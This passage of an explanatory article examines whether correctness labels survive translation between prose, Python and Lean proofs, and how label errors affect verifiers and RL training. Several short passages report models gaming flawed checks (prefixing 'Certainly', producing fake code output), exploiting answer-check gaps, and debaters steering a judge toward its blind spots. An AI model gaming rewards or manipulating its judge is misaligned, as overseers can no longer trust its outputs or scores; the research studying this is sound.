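# Whether correctness labels stay valid when reasoning is translated into another form

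## Labels, forms of reasoning and translation

A correctness label is a recorded judgement that a piece of reasoning, or one step of it, is correct or incorrect. AI developers collect many such labels to train models and to decide which of a model's arguments to trust. A computer can produce a label easily and exactly when the reasoning is in a form that a program can check, such as code or a formal proof. But people, and many of the models that judge reasoning, mostly read it in ordinary prose. Researchers therefore increasingly check an argument in one form and attach the label to a version of it in another form. A language model usually translates between the two, and if the translation changes the argument, the label may be wrong.

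### One argument in four forms

Take a school exercise: add up the whole numbers from 0 to 100. A prose solution might run like this.

> Twice the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to n is n(n + 1). For n = 0 both sides are 0. If the formula holds for some n, then adding the next number, n + 1, raises twice the sum by 2(n + 1), and n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), which is the same formula for n + 1. So it holds for every n. For n = 100 the sum is half of 100 × 101, or 5,050.

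The simplest way to check this text is with a grading script that compares the last number, 5,050, with an answer key and marks the solution correct if the two match. The script doesn't examine the argument, which matters more as problems get harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics read step-by-step solutions by open models of that year. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found a faulty step in 7 of 200 for grade-school problems and in 259 of 500 for the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. Error rates rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

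The same argument can also be written as a Python program, with the starting case and the step from n to n + 1 as tests.

```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2

assert total(0) == 0
for n in range(1000):
    assert total(n + 1) == total(n) + (n + 1)
```

A test suite is a collection of checks, like these `assert` lines, that run the program on chosen inputs and compare each result with what the tests' author expects. Here all the tests pass, so the formula is correct for every n up to 1,000. The tests don't show whether it holds for 1,001, although in this case a reader can see that it continues to hold.

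A proof in Lean has no such upper limit. Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing formal proofs with a program that checks them.

```lean
theorem twice_sum (n : ℕ) :
    2 * ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, mul_add, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem and the rest proves it. `Finset.range (n + 1)` stands for the natural numbers less than n + 1, that is, 0 to n. The proof is a variant of one in *Elementary Number Theory*, a chapter of a Lean textbook. The chapter's version puts the division by two into the statement and clears it in the first step. If Lean accepts the proof, the formula holds for every natural number.

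The last form is a one-sentence summary: "By induction, the sum of the whole numbers up to n is n(n + 1)/2." No program can run or check this sentence as it stands. A reader who finds it convincing may have reconstructed the argument or may just remember the formula from school.

Now suppose that Lean accepts the formal proof and somebody records "correct" beside the summary. The Lean proof is then the judged form, the version that was checked, and the summary is the labelled form, the version that carries the label and that people or models go on to read. When an expert checks the prose solution line by line, the two forms are the same. The label on the summary, however, depends on the unchecked assumption that the summary and the Lean proof make the same claim.

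### What a proof assistant and a logic solver establish

A Lean user writes a statement and then a series of tactics, which are commands such as `induction` and `ring` that build a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

Saying that a Lean proof "checks" can mean several things. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The everyday check is a pair of blue tick marks in the editor, which appear even when the theorem depends on an earlier result whose proof contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes such gaps. The manual recommends a tool named comparator for proofs from a source that might try to cheat, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated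 proofs in this category. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, checks that its statement matches a trusted copy, and can run several independently written kernels on it.

Even under the strictest check, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the one its author meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes a user who defines a complicated formula, names it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and proves it. The code compiles and the proof is valid, but the formula may have nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Lean's mathematical library does not already state, the guidelines require an expert to compare the formal statement with the mathematical claim.

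A logic solver checks only whether all the formulas in a given set can be true at once. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how this check can test an argument. The premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and the proposed conclusion is C. The solver takes the premises together with "not C" and searches for an assignment of true or false to A, B and C that makes every formula in the set true. No such assignment exists, so C follows from the premises.

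The method also works on single steps. Suppose a model derives B from "A" and "if A then B", and then derives C from "B" and the same "if A then B". The first step passes. For the second, the solver finds a counterexample in which A and B are true and C is false, so the step is incorrect because the model cited the wrong premise. C does follow from the full set of premises, so a check of the final answer alone would have passed this solution.

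### Why developers want labels on steps

None of these programs can judge the prose solution directly. A learned verifier can, because it is a language model trained on labelled examples to predict whether reasoning is correct. A verifier that scores each step separately is called a process reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that a learned verifier outputs a prediction, while a solver or test suite reports the result of an actual test. A model trained against a learned verifier may produce wrong arguments that score well.

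Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built an influential verifier of this kind at OpenAI. They trained a version of GPT-4 to estimate, after each step, the probability that the step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. The verifier then chose among 100 attempts at each of a set of recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It chose an attempt with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final results and 61.3% for a majority vote among the attempts. The two verifiers were trained on different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of verifier on the same solutions.

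Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels work better because they give a model more information. On hard problems most attempts contain a mistake, so labelling a whole solution "wrong" teaches a model little. A step label shows where the reasoning failed and how much of it was sound before that. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found step labels and result labels about equally good at producing right answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to the amount of supervision. In their smaller experiment, step labels did better at every size of data set, but training on a small number of solutions with step labels worked about as well as training on a large number labelled only by result.

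Step labels also matter for oversight. A model rewarded only for its final answers can be rewarded for bad reasoning, and in the worst case it learns to exploit gaps in the answer check. Rewarding steps that a person would endorse trains the reasoning directly and leaves a record that a person can inspect.

### What human step labels cost

In 2023 there was no simple way to automate step labels, so the OpenAI team paid people to write them. The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, then removed quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which make up the PRM800K dataset. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no model solution, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. "Negative" covered unreasonable steps as well as incorrect ones, so the label is slightly broader than a judgement of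 correctness. Later work often treats the data as ground truth, although labellers only had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions to join the main phase of the project.

ProcessBench had more expert annotators and harder problems. Zheng and colleagues asked them to mark only the earliest error in each solution, because the status of later steps is debatable. For example, if a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Three experts read each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five agreed. Disagreement was common even among the solutions they kept. In the Omni-MATH solutions found to contain an error, the first three experts all picked the same step only 47.8% of the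 time. The experts had reference solutions, which the team had added after annotators became hesitant without them.

A cheaper method uses a language model to label each step. The model continues the solution from that step many times, and the label is based on how often the continuations reach the known answer. Kamoi and colleagues describe the labels as noisy and the process as expensive, since every step needs several runs of the model. The method also needs a known final answer, which a proof does not have.

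A proof checker looks attractive by comparison, because its verdicts stay consistent however many proofs it checks, and it needs no answer key. However, it can only check proofs written in a formal language.

### Two routes from checker to prose

One way around the difficulty is to translate prose into a formal language, a task known as autoformalization. A checker tests the translation, and the result is applied to the original text. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) gives the example of a puzzle in English: all squares have four sides, all four-sided things are shapes, so are all squares shapes? A language model turns the sentences into logical formulas. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, confirms that the last follows from the other two, and the system answers "true" to the English question. Some systems apply the same procedure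 to individual steps. Safe uses Lean to check each step of a prose solution, and LeanTutor does the same for students' proofs.

Under Mensfelt and colleagues' definition, a translation counts as a formalization only if it preserves the meaning that matters for the task. They distinguish this requirement from the practical tests used in its place. In the puzzle, the test was whether the final answer was correct, and they point out that a correct answer does not guarantee a correct translation. They believe that no fully formal test can guarantee that the meaning was preserved, even in principle, because the original is informal.

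Translation can also go from a formal proof or program to prose. A model or a person writes the proof or program, the checker accepts it, and a language model then rewrites it as prose. For proofs, this is called informalization, and the summary of the Lean proof above is an example. A written explanation of a program that has passed its tests is produced the same way. Because the check happens before the prose is written, no checker has examined the prose that carries the label. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each prose step alongside its Lean counterpart, and labels the prose step with the result of Lean's check on the counterpart.

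Translation can introduce a mistake, remove one or change the claim, and even light rewriting can alter the content. While preparing ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had a language model insert paragraph breaks into solutions without changing anything else, but it altered the content in under 0.5% of cases. Experts read the solutions after this step, so their labels apply to the reformatted text. If they had read the solutions before it, some labels might have been attached to arguments that no expert had seen.

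A small mistake in translating the theorem about the sum from 0 to n can make its correctness label false. Suppose a model overlooks the "+ 1" in `Finset.range (n + 1)` and summarizes the theorem as "the sum of the whole numbers below n is n(n + 1)/2". This summary is false, because for n = 3 the numbers below n add up to 3 and the formula gives 6. Lean made no error and the formal proof is still valid, but the record beside the summary still reads "correct". The question is therefore when a verdict on the form that was checked is also true of the labelled form, which is what people and models read.

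## When a label stays valid, and how error rates combine

A label stays valid after translation if the verdict on the form that was judged is also true of the form that carries the label, even if the two differ a good deal in wording and detail. For the verdict to carry over reliably, the label needs a definite meaning, the translation has to preserve bad arguments as faithfully as good ones, the steps of the two versions have to correspond, and both versions have to meet the same standard of justification.

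### Conditions for survival

"Correct" can mean that the final answer is right, that a theorem is true, that a step follows from what precedes it or that a program passed its tests. The Python program for the sum from 0 to n passed its tests, which only covered n up to 1,000. If a prose description of the program is also labeled "correct", readers will probably think the formula holds for every n. A label that states what was checked, such as "agrees with direct addition up to n = 1,000", avoids the misunderstanding.

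Step labels based on how often a language model goes on to reach the known answer have a similar weakness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that these labels depend on the model as well as on the step. A wrong step scores well if the model later corrects itself, and a sound step scores badly if the model later makes a mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026) raise the same issue for answer checks in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. When a right answer rests on flawed steps, the answer should be labelled correct, but the reasoning should not be labelled valid.

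"Incorrect" also needs a definition, because datasets use the label differently. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who label prose steps with Lean's verdicts, mark the first failing step and every later step as incorrect, so even a flawless step counts as incorrect if it comes after a mistake. In PRMBench, a benchmark for verifiers, only the faulty steps count as incorrect by default, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to score their verifiers on it with a different measure.

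A translation also has to preserve the property when the argument is wrong. In the benchmark *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) require a system that translates prose into Lean to turn valid steps into true formal statements and invalid steps into false ones. They give the example of a step that assumes a > b and b > c and concludes that c > a. A faithful translator writes down that false claim, and Lean can refute it. If the translator writes a > c instead, Lean can prove the statement, and the faulty prose step is marked correct. Tests that use only correct arguments can't reveal this problem, and Cornish and colleagues note that earlier evaluations typically assumed correct inputs.

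For labels on single steps, the units in the two versions also have to match. Mensfelt and colleagues observe that many applications need the two versions to agree at a finer level than the whole text. In the Lean proof about the sum, one line covers the step from n to n + 1, where the prose claims both that adding n + 1 raises twice the sum by 2(n + 1) and that the resulting expression equals (n + 1)(n + 2). If the Lean line failed, a reader couldn't tell from the failure alone which claim was wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pair every prose step with its own Lean step, so an error message in their data points to a single sentence.

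Finally, Lean and human readers require different amounts of justification. A textbook might include the step "divide both sides by x² + 1" without explanation, because any reader can see that x² + 1 is never zero. A Lean version of the step can fail because it lacks a proof of this fact. The step is then incorrect by Lean's standard but not by the textbook's. A step with a bad reason can also be labelled correct. Suppose the prose justifies the claim that n(n + 1) is always even by stating that n is always even. The reason is false, but the conclusion is true and a prover can reach it another way, so Lean accepts the step if the formal version contains only the conclusion. Human annotators also apply a different standard from Lean's. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that those who labelled ProcessBench let a gap in the reasoning pass unless the solution's validity depended on it.

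### Three ways for a translation to go wrong

Cornish and colleagues distinguish three failures, and the theorem about the sum can illustrate all of them. In error induction, translation makes correct reasoning incorrect. The prose theorem, that twice the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to n is n(n + 1), is correct, but the translator writes `Finset.range n`, which stops at n − 1. This makes the formal statement false, and its "incorrect" label would be wrong for the prose.

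In silent correction, the translator turns incorrect reasoning into correct reasoning without reporting the change. Here the prose wrongly refers to the whole numbers below n. The translator corrects this to `Finset.range (n + 1)`, perhaps because it has seen the formula many times. Lean proves the theorem, and the mistaken sentence gets the label "correct".

In semantic drift, the translation has a different meaning from the original, but the verdict happens to match. For example, the translator might turn the sentence about the sum from 0 to n into the statement that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Both claims are true, so the label is correct for both, even though Lean checked only the translation.

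Cornish and colleagues imagine an extreme case of drift, in which a translator turns every valid input into "0 = 0" and every invalid input into "0 = 1". Lean can prove the first and refute the second, so every label survives, but the output retains nothing of the original argument except whether it was valid. Preserving verdicts is therefore a weaker requirement than preserving meaning. The example also shows that a perfect record of surviving labels does not by itself show that Lean's check is useful. Here the check adds no information, because the translator must already have determined whether each argument is valid in order to choose between "0 = 0" and "0 = 1".

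Whether drift matters depends on what the translation is used for. If a developer wants only a yes or no beside each step, the label is correct for that step, though by luck. If somebody relies on the formal statement as a record of what the prose claimed, or uses it to justify a later step, drift is as harmful as the other failures. Mensfelt and colleagues allow two different sentences to share a formalization when both describe the same state of affairs under the chosen criterion of equivalence. Having the same verdict would be such a criterion, but hardly anyone would call it sameness of meaning.

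Drift is the hardest of the three to detect with a proof checker. Researchers can detect a silent correction when Lean proves the translation of an input they know is invalid, and error induction when Lean refutes the translation of an input they know is valid. With drift, Lean returns the verdict they expect. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, therefore treat acceptance by the prover and preservation of meaning as separate requirements. To test whether meaning is preserved, they check whether each formal symbol stands for something in the source or a standard definition, whether each formal statement means the same as its source sentence, and whether any claim in the source is missing from the translation. They use a language model for these checks, so the results can be wrong.

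### How many labels survive

To illustrate how the error rates combine, suppose 900 of 1,000 arguments are correct. A translator makes 2% of the correct ones incorrect and silently corrects 50% of the incorrect ones.

| | Translation correct | Translation incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct (900) | 882 | 18 |
| Original incorrect (100) | 50 | 50 |

The verdict is the same on both sides in 882 + 50 = 932 cases, so 93.2% of labels survive. In general, if a share p of the originals is correct, e is the rate of error induction and s the rate of silent correction, the share of surviving labels is

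p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − s).

When most originals are correct, p is close to 1, so s has little effect on the total. In this example, even a translator that repaired every mistake would reach only 88.2%.

The harm depends on which version the experts judge. Suppose they judge the originals and a developer copies their labels to the translations. Half of the 100 translations labeled "incorrect" are in fact correct. If the developer instead marked every translation "correct", the labels would be right in 932 cases, the same number as with the experts' labels.

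Now suppose that a checker judges the translations and we apply its verdicts to the originals. The checker finds 68 translations incorrect, and 18 of these verdicts, about a quarter, are wrong about the original. The error rate is lower among the 932 "correct" verdicts, of which 50, or about 5%, are wrong. But those 50 are half of all the mistakes in the originals, so the check misses half of what it was meant to find.

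### What "verified" is worth

The table assumes that the checker can settle every translation. In practice the translator sometimes produces nothing that Lean can read, and a prover sometimes fails to find a proof that exists. A system may therefore record only whether it managed to verify a step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it verifies 90% of valid prose steps and 30% of invalid ones. How far a reader should trust the word "verified" then depends on how many steps were valid to begin with. If v is that share, Bayes' rule gives

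P(valid, given "verified") = 0.9v / (0.9v + 0.3(1 − v)).

If 70% of 1,000 steps are valid, the system verifies 630 valid steps and 90 invalid ones, so 87.5% of "verified" steps are valid. If only 30% are valid, the same translator and prover verify 270 valid steps and 210 invalid ones, so only 56% of "verified" steps are valid. Since models make more mistakes on harder problems, a system that does well on school exercises may be much less reliable on research mathematics, even if its own error rates don't change.

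A step that the system fails to verify is more likely to be invalid when the steps are worse overall. Of the unverified steps, 75% are invalid in the first case and 94% in the second.

Adding another check, such as a language model that compares the formal statement with the prose, can let more wrong translations through when a system keeps revising its translation until every check passes. If the new check rejects a correct translation, the system keeps revising and may stop at a wrong one that passes every check. Let c be the share of problems on which the original system returns a correct translation, and w the share on which it returns a wrong one that has passed every check. Suppose the new check rejects a fraction f of those correct translations and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the new check doesn't change which candidate translations the system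 produces, the new share of wrong translations that pass lies between mw and w + cf.

For example, suppose c is 60%, w is 10%, f is 5% and m is 40% (all invented). The share of wrong translations that pass could fall to 4% or rise to 13%. So a check that catches most wrong translations may do more harm than good if it also rejects correct ones. If it never rejects a correct translation, it can't raise the share.

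### Long proofs and repeated mistakes

Small error rates add up over a long proof. The proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labelled have about 14 steps on average. If each label has a 98% chance of surviving translation and the errors are independent, the chance that all 14 labels are right is 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%. At 95% per label, it is 49%. For 95% of such proofs to have all their labels right, the survival rate per label would have to be about 99.6%.

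Errors are often not independent, though. A translator that overlooks the "+ 1" in one line is likely to overlook it in the next, and a misread definition at the start can spoil every step that uses it. If 98% of labels stay valid on average, the share of 14-step proofs with only true labels can be as high as 98%, if the false labels all fall in the same few proofs, or as low as 72%, if no proof has more than one. Clustering therefore leaves more proofs with only true labels than independence would, but the affected proofs have many false labels each.

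Labelling rules can also create clusters of false labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark everything after the first failure as incorrect, so one false verdict also affects the labels of later steps. If Lean rejects the fifth step of a sound 14-step proof because of a formal detail, and the review of such failures misses the mistake, the ten labels from that step onward are false.

Clustered errors are a bigger problem when developers repeat the check to catch mistakes. Suppose a translator silently corrects half of all faulty steps, and a developer accepts a step only if two separate translations both pass. If the translator's errors were independent, a quarter of the faulty steps would get through. If the translator makes the same repairs each time, half get through, the same as with one translation.

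Using a different model may help less than one would expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined verdicts of nine leading language models were worth only about two independent votes. Another study they cite, on answer checkers, found that failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The difficulty of the problem may explain part of that figure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that such correlation can be expected more generally because AI systems with shared weights, data and training processes may produce more similar outputs than human researchers do.

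In the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes random from systematic errors by a human judge of debates between AI systems. The distinction also applies to translators. Repeating a question averages out random noise, but only different questions can get around a systematic error. Irving also warns that a low average error rate gives little assurance, because the debaters may steer the judge towards unusual questions, mostly from the small share the judge gets wrong.

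### What wrong labels teach a model

Developers use many of these labels to train verifiers, so it matters how false labels affect training. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this on a small model that sorts messages into categories. When they replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by 3.4 points. When they replaced the same share with the category that the model already confused most often, it fell by 7.4 points. They ran each test only once and chose the confusing categories partly from the test data, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, the direction makes sense, because random errors partly cancel out, while a model can learn consistent errors as a rule.

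A model can learn to repeat its labeller's errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) describes a model that learned to find names in text from a language model's labels. When the trained model missed a name or marked only part of one, the language model had made an error at the same place about 80% of the time. When the trained model put a name in the wrong category, the figure was only 55%.

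Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze a simple class of learners mathematically. The student inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The accuracy of labels therefore doesn't determine how useful they are for training.

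Errors in verdicts matter more when the verdicts serve as rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens if the check makes random mistakes. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the share of correct attempts that the check accepts minus the share of incorrect attempts it accepts. If the difference is positive, the model still learns, and the errors mainly slow it down. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on programming tasks showed the same turning point at zero. For the invented system that verifies 90% of valid steps and 30% of invalid ones, the difference is 0.6, so random errors at these rates would slow learning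 but not reverse it. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or the model is penalised for moving far from its starting point.

Systematic errors can do much more damage than random ones, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small open models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to the check. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematic errors that rejected correct answers were also fairly harmless. When the check rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

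Wrongly accepting particular kinds of answers was worse. When the check accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word, mostly kept reasoning correctly and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write imitation code with made-up output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, compared with 85.6% under a faultless check. The initial error rate was a poor guide to these outcomes. In another test, accepting wrong answers close to the right one on only one side produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but the models ended up worse.

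Wrong answer keys are a less artificial case. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems whose recorded answers were all mistakes made by a language model. It scored 8 to 10% lower than the same model trained on clean data. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers that work had labelled wrong were right. When half of the answers were wrong, methods for correcting noisy rewards did no better than ordinary training. Some of these methods assume that errors don't depend on the question, but a model's own mistakes do. An answer key of random numbers did even more harm and left the model worse than before training, so random errors are tolerable only while the labels still carry some information.

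Silent correction is probably one of the more dangerous errors. A translator is most likely to repair mistakes it recognises, such as a wrong sign or a range that stops one number short, and is likely to repair them the same way each time. Applying the translation's verdict to the original prose then marks each of these faulty steps as correct. A verifier trained on these verdicts could learn to accept the mistake, and a model trained against that verifier could then be rewarded for making it.

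## Formal statements that differ from the original problem

If a translator changes a problem's meaning when writing it in Lean, even a valid proof establishes a different claim, so a correctness label based on that proof may be false for the original English problem.

### From an English problem to a Lean statement

Autoformalizing a statement usually takes three steps. A language model translates the English problem into a Lean theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The Lean compiler checks the code. If it compiles, a judge, usually another language model, compares the statement with the English. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to alternate between writing and judging within one response, so that it can revise a statement when it finds a fault. The final statement earned a reward only if it compiled and a separate judge found it consistent with the problem.

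Compiling in Lean shows that a statement is well formed, meaning that every symbol is defined and every function receives the kind of object it expects. Lean rejects the square root of a triangle but accepts `2 + 2 = 5` as a statement, because both sides are numbers. *Sage* (2026) points out that when `sorry` stands in for the proof, a translation can lose an essential hypothesis or become trivial and still compile.

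The share of statements that compile can therefore be a poor guide to quality. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested several autoformalizers on theorems, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. Kimina's statements compiled most often, for 27.3% of the items, but only 8.4% of those that compiled were faithful. ReForm's statements compiled for 19.0% of the items, and 48.4% of those were faithful, so ReForm produced about four times as many faithful statements that compiled. The faithfulness figures are rough, because they come from a model whose judgments matched human labels on only 75% of statements in a separate test.

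### How the meaning changes

The simplest change is a dropped hypothesis. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) collected examples from five benchmarks, sets of formal problems that developers use to compare provers, in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. In one competition problem, the solver is given 997 points in the plane and must prove that the midpoints of pairs of these points include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement was false even though the competition problem is sound.

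When the condition is missing from the conclusion, the problem may become trivial instead. One textbook exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version allows p to be any natural number, so the subgroup containing only the identity element meets the requirement with p = 1.

A translator can also add hypotheses. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) discusses a contest equation that contains three fractions and has 13 as its only positive solution. The Lean version adds assumptions that each denominator is nonzero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because the contestants had to work without them. This is a mild case, and one could defend the added assumptions, since most readers take it for granted that the fractions in an equation are defined.

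Choosing the wrong number type can even reverse a problem's claim. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N contains these numbers and 1, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so b² − 4b is 0 instead of negative for b = 1, 2 and 3, and the formula gives 5 each time. N therefore loses both 1 and 2 and becomes a proper subset of M.

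Similarly, a library function can differ from the function of the same name taught in school. Lean's mathematical library extends real powers to negative numbers with a formula that suits more advanced work but gives 1, not −2, for the cube root of −8. This made a miniF2F problem about cube roots false in Lean, and Ospanov and colleagues formally proved the counterexample.

Contradictory assumptions are worse still, because they make any conclusion provable. One olympiad problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b whose smallest period is N, meaning that the word repeats every N letters and not at any shorter interval. The Lean version assumed that no number below N, including 0, is a period. But every word matches itself after a shift of 0, so no word satisfies the assumptions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that relies on this contradiction alone, without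 any reasoning about words. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

The formal goal may be easier than the original one. A 1983 olympiad problem requires proving an inequality about triangles and determining when equality holds. A common Lean version includes only the inequality. A multiple-choice problem requires finding the maximum of an expression, which is 112, but the Lean version requires only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112. That statement would also be true with 200 in place of 112, so proving it does not show that 112 is the maximum.

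Problems that ask the solver to find something are hard to formalize. If the Lean statement includes the answer, the prover has less to do than the contestant. Ospanov and colleagues sometimes leave a blank for the prover to fill, as in a problem that asks for all pairs of whole numbers satisfying an equation. But the Lean code for that problem still allows a prover to fill the blank with "the pairs that satisfy the equation".

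The same conjecture can also have formal versions of different strength. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The conjecture is false, and Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a formal proof that the bound fails for every C. According to the package's description, this result is weaker than another Lean problem about the same conjecture, which requires a fixed larger power of n. Both theorems can be described as "the unit distance conjecture is false", so a reader needs the package's description to know which one Lean has checked.

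### The extreme value theorem and what readers assume

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show how slightly a formal statement can differ from the original problem, using the well-known theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. They give three Lean versions of the theorem, which all compile. Each assumes that K is a compact set of real numbers and that f is continuous on K.

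| Version | Assumes K is nonempty | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | true and faithful |
| B | no | the same as in A | false |
| C | yes | for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) | true but trivial |

Version B is false for the empty set, which is compact but has no point where a maximum could occur. Yet B is the literal translation, because the English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty. Mathematicians assume that condition, usually without noticing, so the faithful version has to add it.

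Version C has all the right assumptions but reverses the order of "some x" and "every y". In A, a single x has to work for every y. In C, x may depend on y, so choosing x = y proves the theorem without using compactness or continuity.

Lean can refute B, so a true theorem would be labeled "incorrect", which is error induction. Lean can prove C, so the English theorem would get the right label by luck, which is semantic drift. Reordering the quantifiers does more harm when the source is wrong. For example, the claim that every continuous function on a bounded set attains its maximum is false, because f(x) = x has no maximum on the open interval (0, 1). Reversing the quantifiers makes this claim trivially provable too, so a false sentence would be labeled "correct".

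The example also shows why a rule such as "translate exactly what is written" does not work. A translator has to add "nonempty" to the first sentence, because every reader assumes it, but must not add "closed" to the second, because the writer left it out by mistake and adding it would silently correct the error. The grammar of the sentences does not distinguish the two cases, so the translator has to know what mathematicians take for granted.

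Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness reflects this by counting a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to nearly all the formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept. The definition excludes B, but taken literally it admits C. A and C are both theorems, and any two theorems are provably equivalent, since one can prove each without using the other. A workable test must therefore limit what the proof of equivalence may use.

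Sometimes the original problem is wrong. A problem in the benchmark ProverBench gives the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. A faithful Lean statement of the problem would therefore be false. The actual Lean statement omits the definition of u as y − 2x.

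It can also be debatable whether an error lies in the source or in the translation. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on a Lean forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement. Terence Tao, in a comment that appears in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, but by Tao's account the error was in Erdős's own statement. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, had to work out the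 most sensible version.

### How often statements drift

Mohammad and Sheikh report that 19% of one autoformalizer's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning, based on a pilot study in which people labelled 400 randomly sampled outputs. Four kinds of change, including altered quantifiers, omitted hypotheses and wrong types, accounted for 94% of these cases. If all 400 outputs were from analysis, sampling error alone gives a range of about 15% to 23%. Mohammad and Sheikh do not name the autoformalizer or describe how people labelled the pilot outputs, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate for one system. In a separate experiment on 384 outputs that two experts had labelled, the rate without any correction was 19.4%.

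The problem's wording also affects the outcome. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) gives examples in which rewording a problem without changing its mathematics turned a correct Lean statement into one that an automatic test no longer matched to the reference. The test found equivalence in 50% of 1,368 miniF2F rewordings that changed only the text's wordiness. The true rate is probably higher, because the test misses some equivalent statements.

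### An olympiad that starts from English

miniF2F is a benchmark of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions, each in English and in Lean. Researchers usually report two separate scores on it: how many statements a model translates correctly, and how many of the ready-made Lean statements a prover can prove. Ospanov and colleagues asked how well an AI system would do if it had to sit the competition, starting from the English.

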